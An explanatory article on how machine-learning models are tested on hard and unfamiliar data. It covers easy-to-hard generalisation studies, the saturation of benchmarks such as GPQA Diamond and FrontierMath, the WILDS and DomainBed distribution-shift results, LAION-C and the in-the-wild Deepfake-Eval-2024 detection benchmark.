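The SGR is the accuracy gain from easy examples divided by the gain from hard examples, with both gains measured on the hard test questions relative to using no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 7/10, or 70%.

All six estimates were between 70% and 100%, but most of them are very uncertain. These are four of the six, with 95% confidence intervals:

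| Dataset and measure of difficulty | Hard questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU science subjects, high school or college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia), reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |

Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the ARC estimate is precise. The others are imprecise partly because the ratio varies widely when the gap in its denominator is small.

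The benefit also shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade examples.

Kordi and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They took six datasets from a public leaderboard that had recorded the answers of more than 4,000 models on each, estimated the difficulty of every question with IRT, and split each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Fine-tuning helped most on bins close to the one used for training. The gain shrank with distance, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Models trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, for example, did well on neighbouring bins but deteriorated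 quickly from the sixth bin on. Hard training data did not reliably help with easy questions either, and on BBH, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at them.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured. If human ratings hardly match what is difficult for models, a set of "easy" examples chosen by school grade will include many that are hard for a model, so the model has in effect trained on a mixture of easy and hard examples. Ten bins also allow bigger jumps in difficulty than two or three. Both points are plausible, but the first can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a difficulty measure based on smaller models' predictions and still found a high SGR.

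Two other differences may matter as much. Hase and colleagues mostly put examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which can bring out abilities a model already has. Their fine-tuning runs used 160 examples and changed few parameters. Kordi and colleagues changed all the parameters of models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and trained on each bin five times. This could damage existing skills, which would explain why accuracy sometimes fell below its level before this training.

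The comparisons also differ. The SGR compares training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain over no training. On ARC, they found almost no gain from training on any difficulty bin. If training on hard examples doesn't help either, there is no gap to recover, so a near-zero gain from easy examples doesn't contradict a high SGR. The MMLU-Pro results are harder to reconcile, because training on nearby bins did help there.

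Kordi and colleagues advise including easy questions as well as hard ones in a test set, because a good score on the hardest problems doesn't guarantee a good score on the rest. A writer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly misses one GSM8K question, although the question is something of a trick and people get it wrong too.

### How quickly hard subsets are used up

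By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, attribute this to fast progress and flaws in the tasks. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing gave a high score. Some tasks had shortcuts, such as one that asked which shape a drawing command produces, where the answer was always "triangle" if the command contained three straight lines.

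The researchers replaced every task with a harder one in the same area, and kept revising until two reference models both scored below 70%. Lengthening a question didn't always make it harder. The reference model did just as well on longer true-or-false logic expressions, because it wrote each one as a line of Python code.

GPQA, the benchmark from which GPQA Diamond is drawn, cost about $120,000 to build by its creator's estimate, or roughly two hours of expert time per question. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023. On 1 September 2026, the best GPQA Diamond score listed by Vals AI, which tests language models independently, was 95.45%, and 17 models scored above 92%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

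The first and seventeenth models in the Vals AI list are three points apart, or six questions. A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Epoch AI reports around 2–3% in its own runs of the test, so the order of the leading models means little.

The best models may also have no room left to improve on Diamond. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts rechecked the Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. If the official answers to all seven are wrong, a perfect solver would score 96.5%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. In the NYU post, GPQA's creator points out that gains beyond such a ceiling would mostly mean that a model had become better at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

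Finding the faulty questions from models' answers alone is difficult. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as suspicious. Weak models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same "wrong" option. A wrong official answer would produce this pattern, but so would a well-made trap, and GPQA's authors set traps on purpose.

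FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, lasted even less time. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

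The two scores are from different versions of the test, the first with 50 problems and the second with a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the versions separately. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The 42% covers all four tiers. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and the best model missed all of those problems only because of the errors, its score would have risen from 5% to 47% after correction. Even then, more than half of the rise to 97.6% must have another cause, most likely better models, though leaked test items can also raise scores.

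### A hard example is not necessarily an unfamiliar one

Difficulty and distribution shift are separate properties. A handwritten 4 that could pass for a 9 is hard to read, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. An X-ray from a new hospital is out of distribution, but a classifier may still classify it correctly if the fracture is obvious.

The same question can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. A random training sample of GSM8K includes problems of every difficulty, so the hardest held-out problems are in-distribution for a model trained on that sample. Those same problems are out-of-distribution for a model that Kordi and colleagues trained only on the easiest tenth, because they left harder problems out of its training data.

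Selecting the hard inputs from an ordinary test set causes a covariate shift, because hard inputs become more common. But these inputs all come from the ordinary test set, so a classifier's score on them is no evidence of how well it would perform with a new scanner or a new kind of forgery.

The reverse mistake is to blame unfamiliarity for errors caused by difficulty. If a classifier does worse at a new hospital, the scans there may look different, or the hospital may treat more ambiguous cases. Having doctors read scans from both hospitals would help distinguish these explanations. If the doctors also do worse on the new hospital's scans, its cases are probably harder. If they do equally well on both, the unfamiliar scans are the likelier cause. IRT difficulties estimated from models' answers can't replace the doctors' readings, because a scan that is easy for a person but unlike anything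 in the models' training data would also get a high difficulty estimate.

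## Test sets drawn from places, times and groups left out of training

Datasets often record where each example came from, such as the hospital that made a scan or the year of a satellite image. A benchmark builder can use these records to test a model on unfamiliar data without deciding which examples are hard. WILDS, a collection by Koh and colleagues, does this for ten tasks, including tumour detection, wildlife monitoring and comment moderation.

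### How WILDS turns metadata into a test

The builders first choose a domain variable *d*, so that each example has an input, a label and a domain. Each domain has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture:

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

Here q_d is the share of the training data that comes from domain *d*. The test data are a mixture with different shares. Testing on entirely new domains is called domain generalisation, and a change in the shares of known domains is a subpopulation shift.

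The builders then assign whole domains to the training, validation or test set. The validation set usually has its own domains, so developers can tune a model on unfamiliar data without using the test domains. Finally, the builders train a standard model and compare its test score with an in-distribution score.

WILDS includes only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues left out several others, including a driving dataset on which a model recognised the types of object in a picture about equally well across changes of weather, time and location. They also tried splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews in other ways, such as by product category or date, and often found only modest drops. The WILDS results therefore show how far performance can fall under a real shift, but not how often such large drops occur.

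### Hospitals, cameras and satellite images

These are the baseline results for three of the datasets. The in-distribution scores come from different kinds of comparison, so the gaps are not directly comparable across datasets.

| Dataset | Domain | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | hospital | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
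| FMoW | year and region | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small squares of lymph-node tissue, cut from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model decides whether the centre of each square contains tumour. Half do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth is for validation and the fifth is for testing. Hospitals stain their tissue differently, which earlier research identified as the main source of variation.

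The 70.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at a sixth. The builders picked the fifth hospital for the test because its slides looked the most distinctive. The same networks averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital, although that figure is somewhat inflated because the fourth hospital's data also determined when training stopped. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The in-distribution score is also rather inflated, because its squares come from the same 30 slides as the training squares.

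iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras, of which 243 were randomly assigned to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. A separate in-distribution test set uses photographs that the training cameras took on different days. Cameras often take several nearly identical pictures in a burst, so each burst is kept within one set.

There are 182 possible labels, including one for pictures with no animal. The main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered species are rare. Average accuracy fell much less than macro F1, from 75.7% to 71.6%, partly because about a third of the pictures are empty. Macro F1 is harder to compare between sets, since it covers only the species present in each one. It was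 37.4 on the validation cameras, higher than on the test cameras, even though average accuracy was lower on the validation cameras, at 62.7%.

In FMoW, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, a forward split in time like that of EMBER2024's ordinary test set. The model's score is its lowest accuracy across five world regions. One model correctly classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. This gap did not appear on images from the training years, so finding it required both newer images and separate results for each region.

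### Choosing the in-distribution comparison

A new domain may be harder as well as unfamiliar, as in the earlier example of a hospital with more ambiguous cases. Developers can check this without human readers by training another model on data from the new domain itself. If it also does badly, the domain is probably hard. Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons, only the first two of which keep the test domains fixed:

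| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Main use in WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | test domains | test domains | none |
| Mixed-to-test | training and test domains | test domains | FMoW, wheat detection |
| Train-to-train | training domains | training domains | Camelyon17, iWildCam |
| Random split | all domains, shuffled | all domains, shuffled | properties of molecules |
| Average | all groups | all groups together | CivilComments, Amazon reviews |

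A test-to-test comparison trains and tests a model on the test domains. To be fair, it needs as much labelled training data from those domains as from the ordinary training domains, and none of the WILDS datasets has that much. WILDS instead uses a mixed-to-test comparison, which replaces part of the training set with examples from the test domains and tests the model on the remaining examples from those domains. This may underestimate how well a model could do in the test domains, because the model has to fit the other domains as well.

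The size of the gap in the wheat dataset depends heavily on which comparison is used. The model has to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, with training fields in Europe and test fields on other continents. Accuracy was 77.1% on new photographs from the training fields and 51.2% on the test fields, a gap of 26 points. When the builders mixed half of the test photographs into the training set, accuracy on the other half rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. The gap in this comparison is 14 points, so nearly half of the original gap may have arisen because the test fields are harder.

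Results for single fields can be even more misleading about how well a model generalises. The European model scored 52.7% on one set of photographs from Kansas and 16.0% on one from Maricopa, but unfamiliarity lowered both scores by similar amounts. Adding test-domain photographs to the training set raised the scores to 73.6% and 34.7%, gains of about 21 and 19 points. The Maricopa pictures have strong contrasts, and leaves hide some of the wheat heads.

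For FMoW, a train-to-train comparison would have given an in-distribution score of about 57% and a gap of 25 points instead of 16. The later images seem harder even for a model trained on some of them.

Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten slides from Camelyon17's test hospital into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a difference of about three standard errors over ten runs. This suggests that at least about 12 points of the drop occurred because the model had not seen that hospital in training. Koh and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since the model still saw only one slide from the hospital.

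The train-to-train comparison is easier to defend for iWildCam because its builders assigned cameras at random. The test cameras should therefore be about as difficult as the training cameras on average, though individual cameras differ a lot.

In one dataset that WILDS left out, performance differed widely by race and location, but distribution shift could not explain the difference. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Training separately on the groups with the worst results did not help, and these groups were not rare, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up over 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

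### Subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

CivilComments tests a subpopulation shift. Crowdworkers labelled about 450,000 comments on online articles as toxic or not, and marked whether each one mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Classifiers can learn to associate mentions of these identities with toxicity and then flag harmless comments that contain them.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the chosen groups:

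worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* / examples in *g*)

The builders made 16 groups by dividing the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones. The division by label is necessary because accuracy across all comments about an identity can hide failure on the toxic ones. If 80 of 100 comments about a religion are non-toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is 80% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the toxic comments.

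Plain training reached 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% in the worst group. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the classifier was less accurate on them in general, so the identities mentioned explain only part of the 36-point gap. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. A more elaborate method that also used mentions of Black identity reached 70.0% in the worst group. This 0.8-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without identity labels.

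Labels may also be less reliable for some groups, if people disagree more about comments on certain identities. A test-to-test comparison could help check this, but the groups are too small. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black identity.

The lowest accuracy among many groups also tends to be an underestimate, because the group with the lowest score may have scored low partly by chance. If 16 separate groups of 200 comments all had a true accuracy of 70%, the expected worst result would be about 64%. Adding more groups or making them smaller would lower it further, so worst-group accuracies are comparable only if the groups are the same. The score for Amazon reviews in WILDS has a milder version of this problem. It is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, 53.8%, which WILDS compares with an average of 71.9%. Some users would fall below the average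 even without any shift.

### Tuning on the target domain

Every training method has settings, such as a learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and someone has to choose them. Choosing the settings that do best on the test domain uses labels from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that some papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule this out. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets and nine training methods, and compares three ways of choosing:

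- Training-domain validation sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out trains with each training domain left out in turn, then picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. DomainBed limits each method to 20 looks at these data and labels the results as invalid for benchmarking.

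Colored MNIST shows the effect of this choice most clearly. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label, but the relation changes from one domain to another. One of the nine methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same simple classifier works best in every training domain. These are the accuracies on the unseen domains:

| Way of choosing settings | Plain training | IRM |
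|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Comparing IRM under oracle selection with plain training under training-domain validation would show a gain of 18 points for IRM. When both use training-domain validation, there is no gain. The oracle results suggest that IRM can find a better model here, but a developer would need labels from the test domain to recognise it.

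Even a change of random seed can produce a large spurious gain. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs would score roughly 82%, about 12 points above the average. That model would be better at the test hospital, but nobody could identify it without labels from that hospital, and it might have no advantage at a new one.

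The separate validation domains in WILDS are meant to avoid this. In the Camelyon17 baseline, tuning on the fourth hospital gave 70.3% accuracy at the fifth, while tuning on held-out squares from the training hospitals gave 65.8%. The second method gave 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals, so the reported gap would have been 33 points instead of 23. For most of the other datasets, the choice of validation set made little difference to accuracy on the test domains.

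In DomainBed, however, training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out. Plain training averaged 67.0% with the first and 63.8% with the second. Most of this difference comes from Colored MNIST, and over the other six datasets the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Koh and colleagues point out that DomainBed's datasets have few domains, which can be as different as photographs and cartoons, whereas many WILDS datasets have dozens or more. A left-out domain is more useful for tuning if it resembles the test domain.

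### Specialised training against plain training

Plain training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average error. Specialised methods also use the domain labels. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Group DRO gives extra weight to the domain with the largest error.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under equal conditions. When they chose settings using validation data from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst, group DRO, averaged 65.5%. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the ways they chose settings.

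Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. This is weaker evidence against the specialised methods, because the new runs used a larger network and altered the training images in more varied ways than most earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the older methods might improve with the same changes.

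An average over seven datasets can obscure a method's benefit on one kind of shift. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, a method that blends images from different domains scored 69.0%, compared with 67.5% for plain training. But choosing the best method for each dataset after seeing the test scores would again be tuning on the test domains.

WILDS gave a similar result with more realistic shifts:

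| Dataset | Plain | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours plain training, because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for plain training and reused them for the other methods. Still, they tuned the penalties of CORAL and IRM separately, and neither method came close to closing a gap between domains. CivilComments, where the methods did bring gains, is the only dataset in the table with just a subpopulation shift. For CORAL and IRM, those gains come from showing the model more examples of the minority groups.

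Recent work has not overturned the DomainBed result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as the reason for running a similar check on models that combine several kinds of input. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives an example of a gain that shrank under equal conditions. For TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, it lists a published accuracy of 56.4% for a specialised method called IB-ERM and 46.1% for plain training. In the paper's own runs, the two methods scored 50.3% and 49.0%, which reduced the lead from about ten points to about one. On Office-Home, its run of IB-ERM did worse than plain training.

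*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports a more favourable result on PACS, where a classifier given a short description of each style, such as "a pencil sketch", beat plain training on pooled data in most configurations. Plain training did not receive these descriptions. The approach is reasonable if the user knows what kind of picture to expect, but that problem is easier than handling an unknown domain.

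The larger change is in the starting point. According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, older methods tried to extract general features from the labelled training domains, while newer ones start from a model trained on a huge web collection and try to preserve what it has already learned. Object detection seems to have fewer methods of its own. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods for classification do not transfer easily because a detector has to find objects as well as name them. For example, if a method makes the features of whole images alike across domains, the background can dominate because the objects take up little of the picture.

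### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reports an average accuracy of 95.0% on PACS for a linear classifier trained on features from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. Plain training in DomainBed had averaged 85.7%. But the sketches in PACS are out-of-distribution only relative to the labelled pictures used to train the linear classifier, because CLIP's training data came from the web, where sketches are common.

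*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks are too easy for models of this size, possibly because the models were trained on similar pictures. The researchers also measured how far apart the domains within each benchmark are in a model's representations, and found that they were not well separated. They propose a harder test, which adapts CLIP to ImageNet and then evaluates it on a wider range of datasets that differ in both classes and kinds of picture.

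The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C, a test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet pictures. These changes were unfamiliar to models trained only on the clean pictures. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with similar defects in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. A web-trained model may therefore score well because it has learned to handle unfamiliar pictures, or because it saw many pictures with similar defects in training.

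Test sets based on a style of picture can also overlap with training data. Li and colleagues cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, which found that such test sets overlap with LAION-400M. Retraining a model without the test-like images would show how much its score depends on them.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to contain pictures that are unlikely to be on the web. It applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet pictures, at five strengths each. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. The test has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and more than 130,000 images.

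The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that its dataset is less familiar than ImageNet-C. First, web searches turned up examples of the distortions used in ImageNet-C. Second, models did worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence, since a distortion can make a picture hard to recognise however familiar it is. Third, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, based on a network's features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim for the collection as a whole, although pictures resembling some of LAION-C's distortions, such as photo mosaics and deliberately glitched images, exist online.

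A further experiment works much like a mixed-to-test comparison. Li and colleagues took a large web-trained model that got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, and trained it on over 336,000 distorted images made from other ImageNet pictures:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
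| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The average rose from 57% to 88%. Training on the distortions therefore recovered about 30 of the 43 points the model had lost, and the remaining 12 or so reflect pictures that are hard even after that training. This split is rough, because the model may have learned tricks that work only on these six distortions.

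Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, and about as well on the other three distortions. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Li and colleagues conclude that models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar pictures. Their comparison is between the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people under a time limit, so it does not describe a typical model. The models' mistakes agreed only weakly with people's, which suggests that the models rely on different cues, probably including the background.

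Robustness to artificial distortions may not carry over to images from a new hospital or camera. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Training on web-scale data also leaves gaps in specialised fields with few public images. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large pretrained models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar military images. For instance, models trained mostly on ordinary colour photographs may work poorly on thermal images.

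## Test sets collected from fakes in circulation

Labelling is the main difficulty with in-the-wild data, which researchers collect as it circulates instead of making it for a study. A faked video on social media has no record of its date and place, so researchers must establish that it is fake before they can test detectors on it.

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, often to show a person doing or saying something that never happened. Most deepfake test sets avoid the difficulty of working out which media are fake. Researchers who make the fakes themselves know every label, but they typically use only a few methods and start from clean source material. Some earlier teams collected fakes from the web by searching for media labelled "deepfake", but most fakes that pose a security risk carry no such label.

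### Collecting and labelling Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on media that people had found suspicious. Its main source was TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where people could submit a link or file to be checked for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from September. The dataset also drew on posts from X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated.

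They removed duplicates with hash functions and by hand, counting two crops of the same video as duplicates. They also discarded images and videos without a realistic human face, which removed cartoons and artwork but also every scene without people.

Seven people then labelled the files. They looked for the original with reverse image search, read reports by fact-checking organisations and compared clips with full-length recordings. They also looked for forensic signs. An image could count as fake if it had at least three typical AI traits, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled text. For videos with speech, the main sign was how well the lips matched the sound. They labelled face swaps made in 2023 or later as fake, because most swaps since then use AI, and labelled older ones "unknown". The researchers excluded all files labelled unknown.

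| Medium | Amount | Real files | Fake files | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 45.1 hours | 1,072 | 964 | 47% |
| Audio | 56.5 hours | 1,110 | 710 | 39% |
| Images | 1,975 images | 767 | 1,208 | 61% |

The material comes from 88 websites and includes 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English.

### Scores close to chance

Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors for each medium, without retraining them. These are the AUROCs, next to those on the test data from each detector's original publication:

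| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The paper reports an average drop of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match the table, but the video scores imply a drop of only about 41%.

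These percentages understate the loss because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A detector whose AUROC falls by 50%, from 1.0 to 0.5, does no better than guessing. For images, the average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so the detectors kept about 8% of their original margin over chance.

Accuracy can hide the fact that a detector labels nearly everything fake. UFD did this with images and still got 63% right, because 61% of the images are fake. P3 did the same with audio, where fakes are less common, and got 36% right.

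Commercial detectors did much better. The researchers tested 22 of them from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024, and reported the results without naming them. They ran every detector on part of the data, then the top three for each medium on all of it. This slightly favours the top three, because they were chosen using part of the test data. The best image detector had an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. The best audio detector reached 0.93 and 89%, and the best video detector 0.79 and 78%. The choice of product also matters, since the third-best video detector had an AUROC of 0.64, about the same as the free detector GenConViT.

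### Training on part of the benchmark

Chandra and colleagues next fine-tuned the open-source detectors on 60% of the data and tested them on the other 40%. All three audio detectors rose to between 0.88 and 0.92. GenConViT rose to 0.82, higher than the best commercial video detector, though its accuracy was slightly lower (75% compared with 78%).

The image detectors improved very little with fine-tuning. The paper reports two different AUROCs for the fine-tuned NPR detector, 0.73 in the main results and 0.55 in the appendix. It also reports the best image accuracy as 69% in the main results but 63% in the text, and the 63% is consistent with the appendix. Later papers that cite 69% as the best open-source result may therefore be repeating an error.

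Chandra and colleagues thought there were probably too few training images. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, used the same split, with 1,161 images for training and 789 for testing, and got 79% to 81% accuracy from three standard image classifiers. The best had an AUROC of 0.89. So there were enough images, at least for networks pretrained on large general collections. The same networks did far worse when they started from random weights.

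Castaneda and colleagues describe their method as UFD with better settings, but they also retrained the whole network. UFD trains only a single layer on top of a fixed network, which they found worked less well.

They chose among 54 combinations of network, pretraining, learning rate and schedule using only 116 validation images. The best combination scored 84.6% on those images and 81% on the test set. Some decline is expected because the highest of 54 scores is likely to be partly luck. The 81% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it can't be distinguished from the 82% scored by the best commercial image detector.

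However, the two figures measure different things. The vendors had not seen the benchmark beforehand, whereas the new classifiers had trained on images from the same platform and the same months, so the test images were in-distribution for them. The classifiers may also have learned shortcuts that hold only in this collection. For example, the most common frame size is 1,280 × 720 for real videos and 576 × 720 for fake ones, and the real videos are longer (97 seconds on average, against 60). A video detector that relied on these differences would do well on the other 40% without being able to recognise fakes from elsewhere.

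Fine-tuning helps separate fakes that are only unfamiliar to a detector from those that are hard to detect. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Afterwards the gap was 5.4%, so the detectors had struggled mainly because they had not seen such videos. But for videos altered outside the face, such as by changing an object or location, the gap grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most video detectors look for signs of tampering in faces, and fine-tuning did not change that.

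Even after fine-tuning, the audio detectors were 17.9% less accurate on clips with background music and missed many more of the fakes among them. People who make audio fakes often add music.

### Whether 90% accuracy is attainable

None of the commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues argue that this level is attainable because people labelling the data agreed more often than that. The head of the labelling team checked about 10% of the files a second time:

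| Medium | Files checked | All disagreements | Real against fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 243 | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Audio | 342 | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Images | 269 | 9% | 0% |

Agreement between labellers doesn't show that a detector can identify a fake, because the labellers could search the web for the original recording or read a fact-check, while a detector gets only the file. If the only proof that a video is fake is the undoctored version on a broadcaster's website, two labellers will agree, but the file may contain nothing that a detector could use. Labellers can also agree and be wrong, since people who follow the same written rules can make the same mistake.

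The 90% figure understates how consistently the labellers told real from fake, because most of their disagreements were about whether to call a file unknown, an answer that the detectors couldn't give. If only confusions between real and fake count as disagreements, the labellers agreed on at least 97.9% of the files in every medium. This suggests that inconsistent labelling lowers a detector's score by at most two or three points. The check doesn't show how much evidence the files themselves contain, which only a better detector, or people restricted to the same files, could help to establish.

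### How the selection affects the scores

People mostly sent TrueMedia.org files they couldn't judge for themselves. An obvious fake or an ordinary holiday photograph had little chance of getting in, so both the fakes and the real files are probably harder than average. Chandra and colleagues say this too, although they also call the set directly representative of deepfakes in the wild. It better represents what people, particularly journalists, were worried about in 2024. It would also lack any fakes so convincing that nobody suspected them.

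Excluding unknown files has the opposite effect because it removes the hardest cases, since a fake with no traceable source and no visible flaws could not be labeled. The remaining fakes tend to have either a documented history or visible flaws, and a detector may be able to use those flaws too.

Fakes are also probably far more common in the set than in ordinary traffic, which affects how far an alarm can be trusted. The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Since 61% of the images in the set are fake, this implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If one image in a hundred were fake, the same rates would mean that only about 40% of flagged images were fake. The true figure might be higher, because everyday photographs are probably easier to recognise as real than the ones people submitted. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026),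 in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify images and videos, argue that a detector's score can be good enough to put a file forward for review but much too weak to support a public accusation.

The audio labels make commercial detectors look better than they are. Nobody can reliably tell a skilled impersonator from a synthetic voice by ear, so when no source settled whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had some suspicious trait and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. Suppose there are 100 fake recordings, 60 of them with a documented source, and a detector catches 70% of both kinds. It catches 42 of the documented fakes and 28 of the others. If the labelling depended on this detector alone, the 12 undocumented fakes it missed would never be labelled fake, and it would appear to have caught 70 of 88, or about 80%.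 The actual rule is less circular because it requires two detectors and a suspicious trait, but the bias is in the same direction. It also affects open-source detectors fine-tuned on these labels, which partly learn to imitate the commercial ones.

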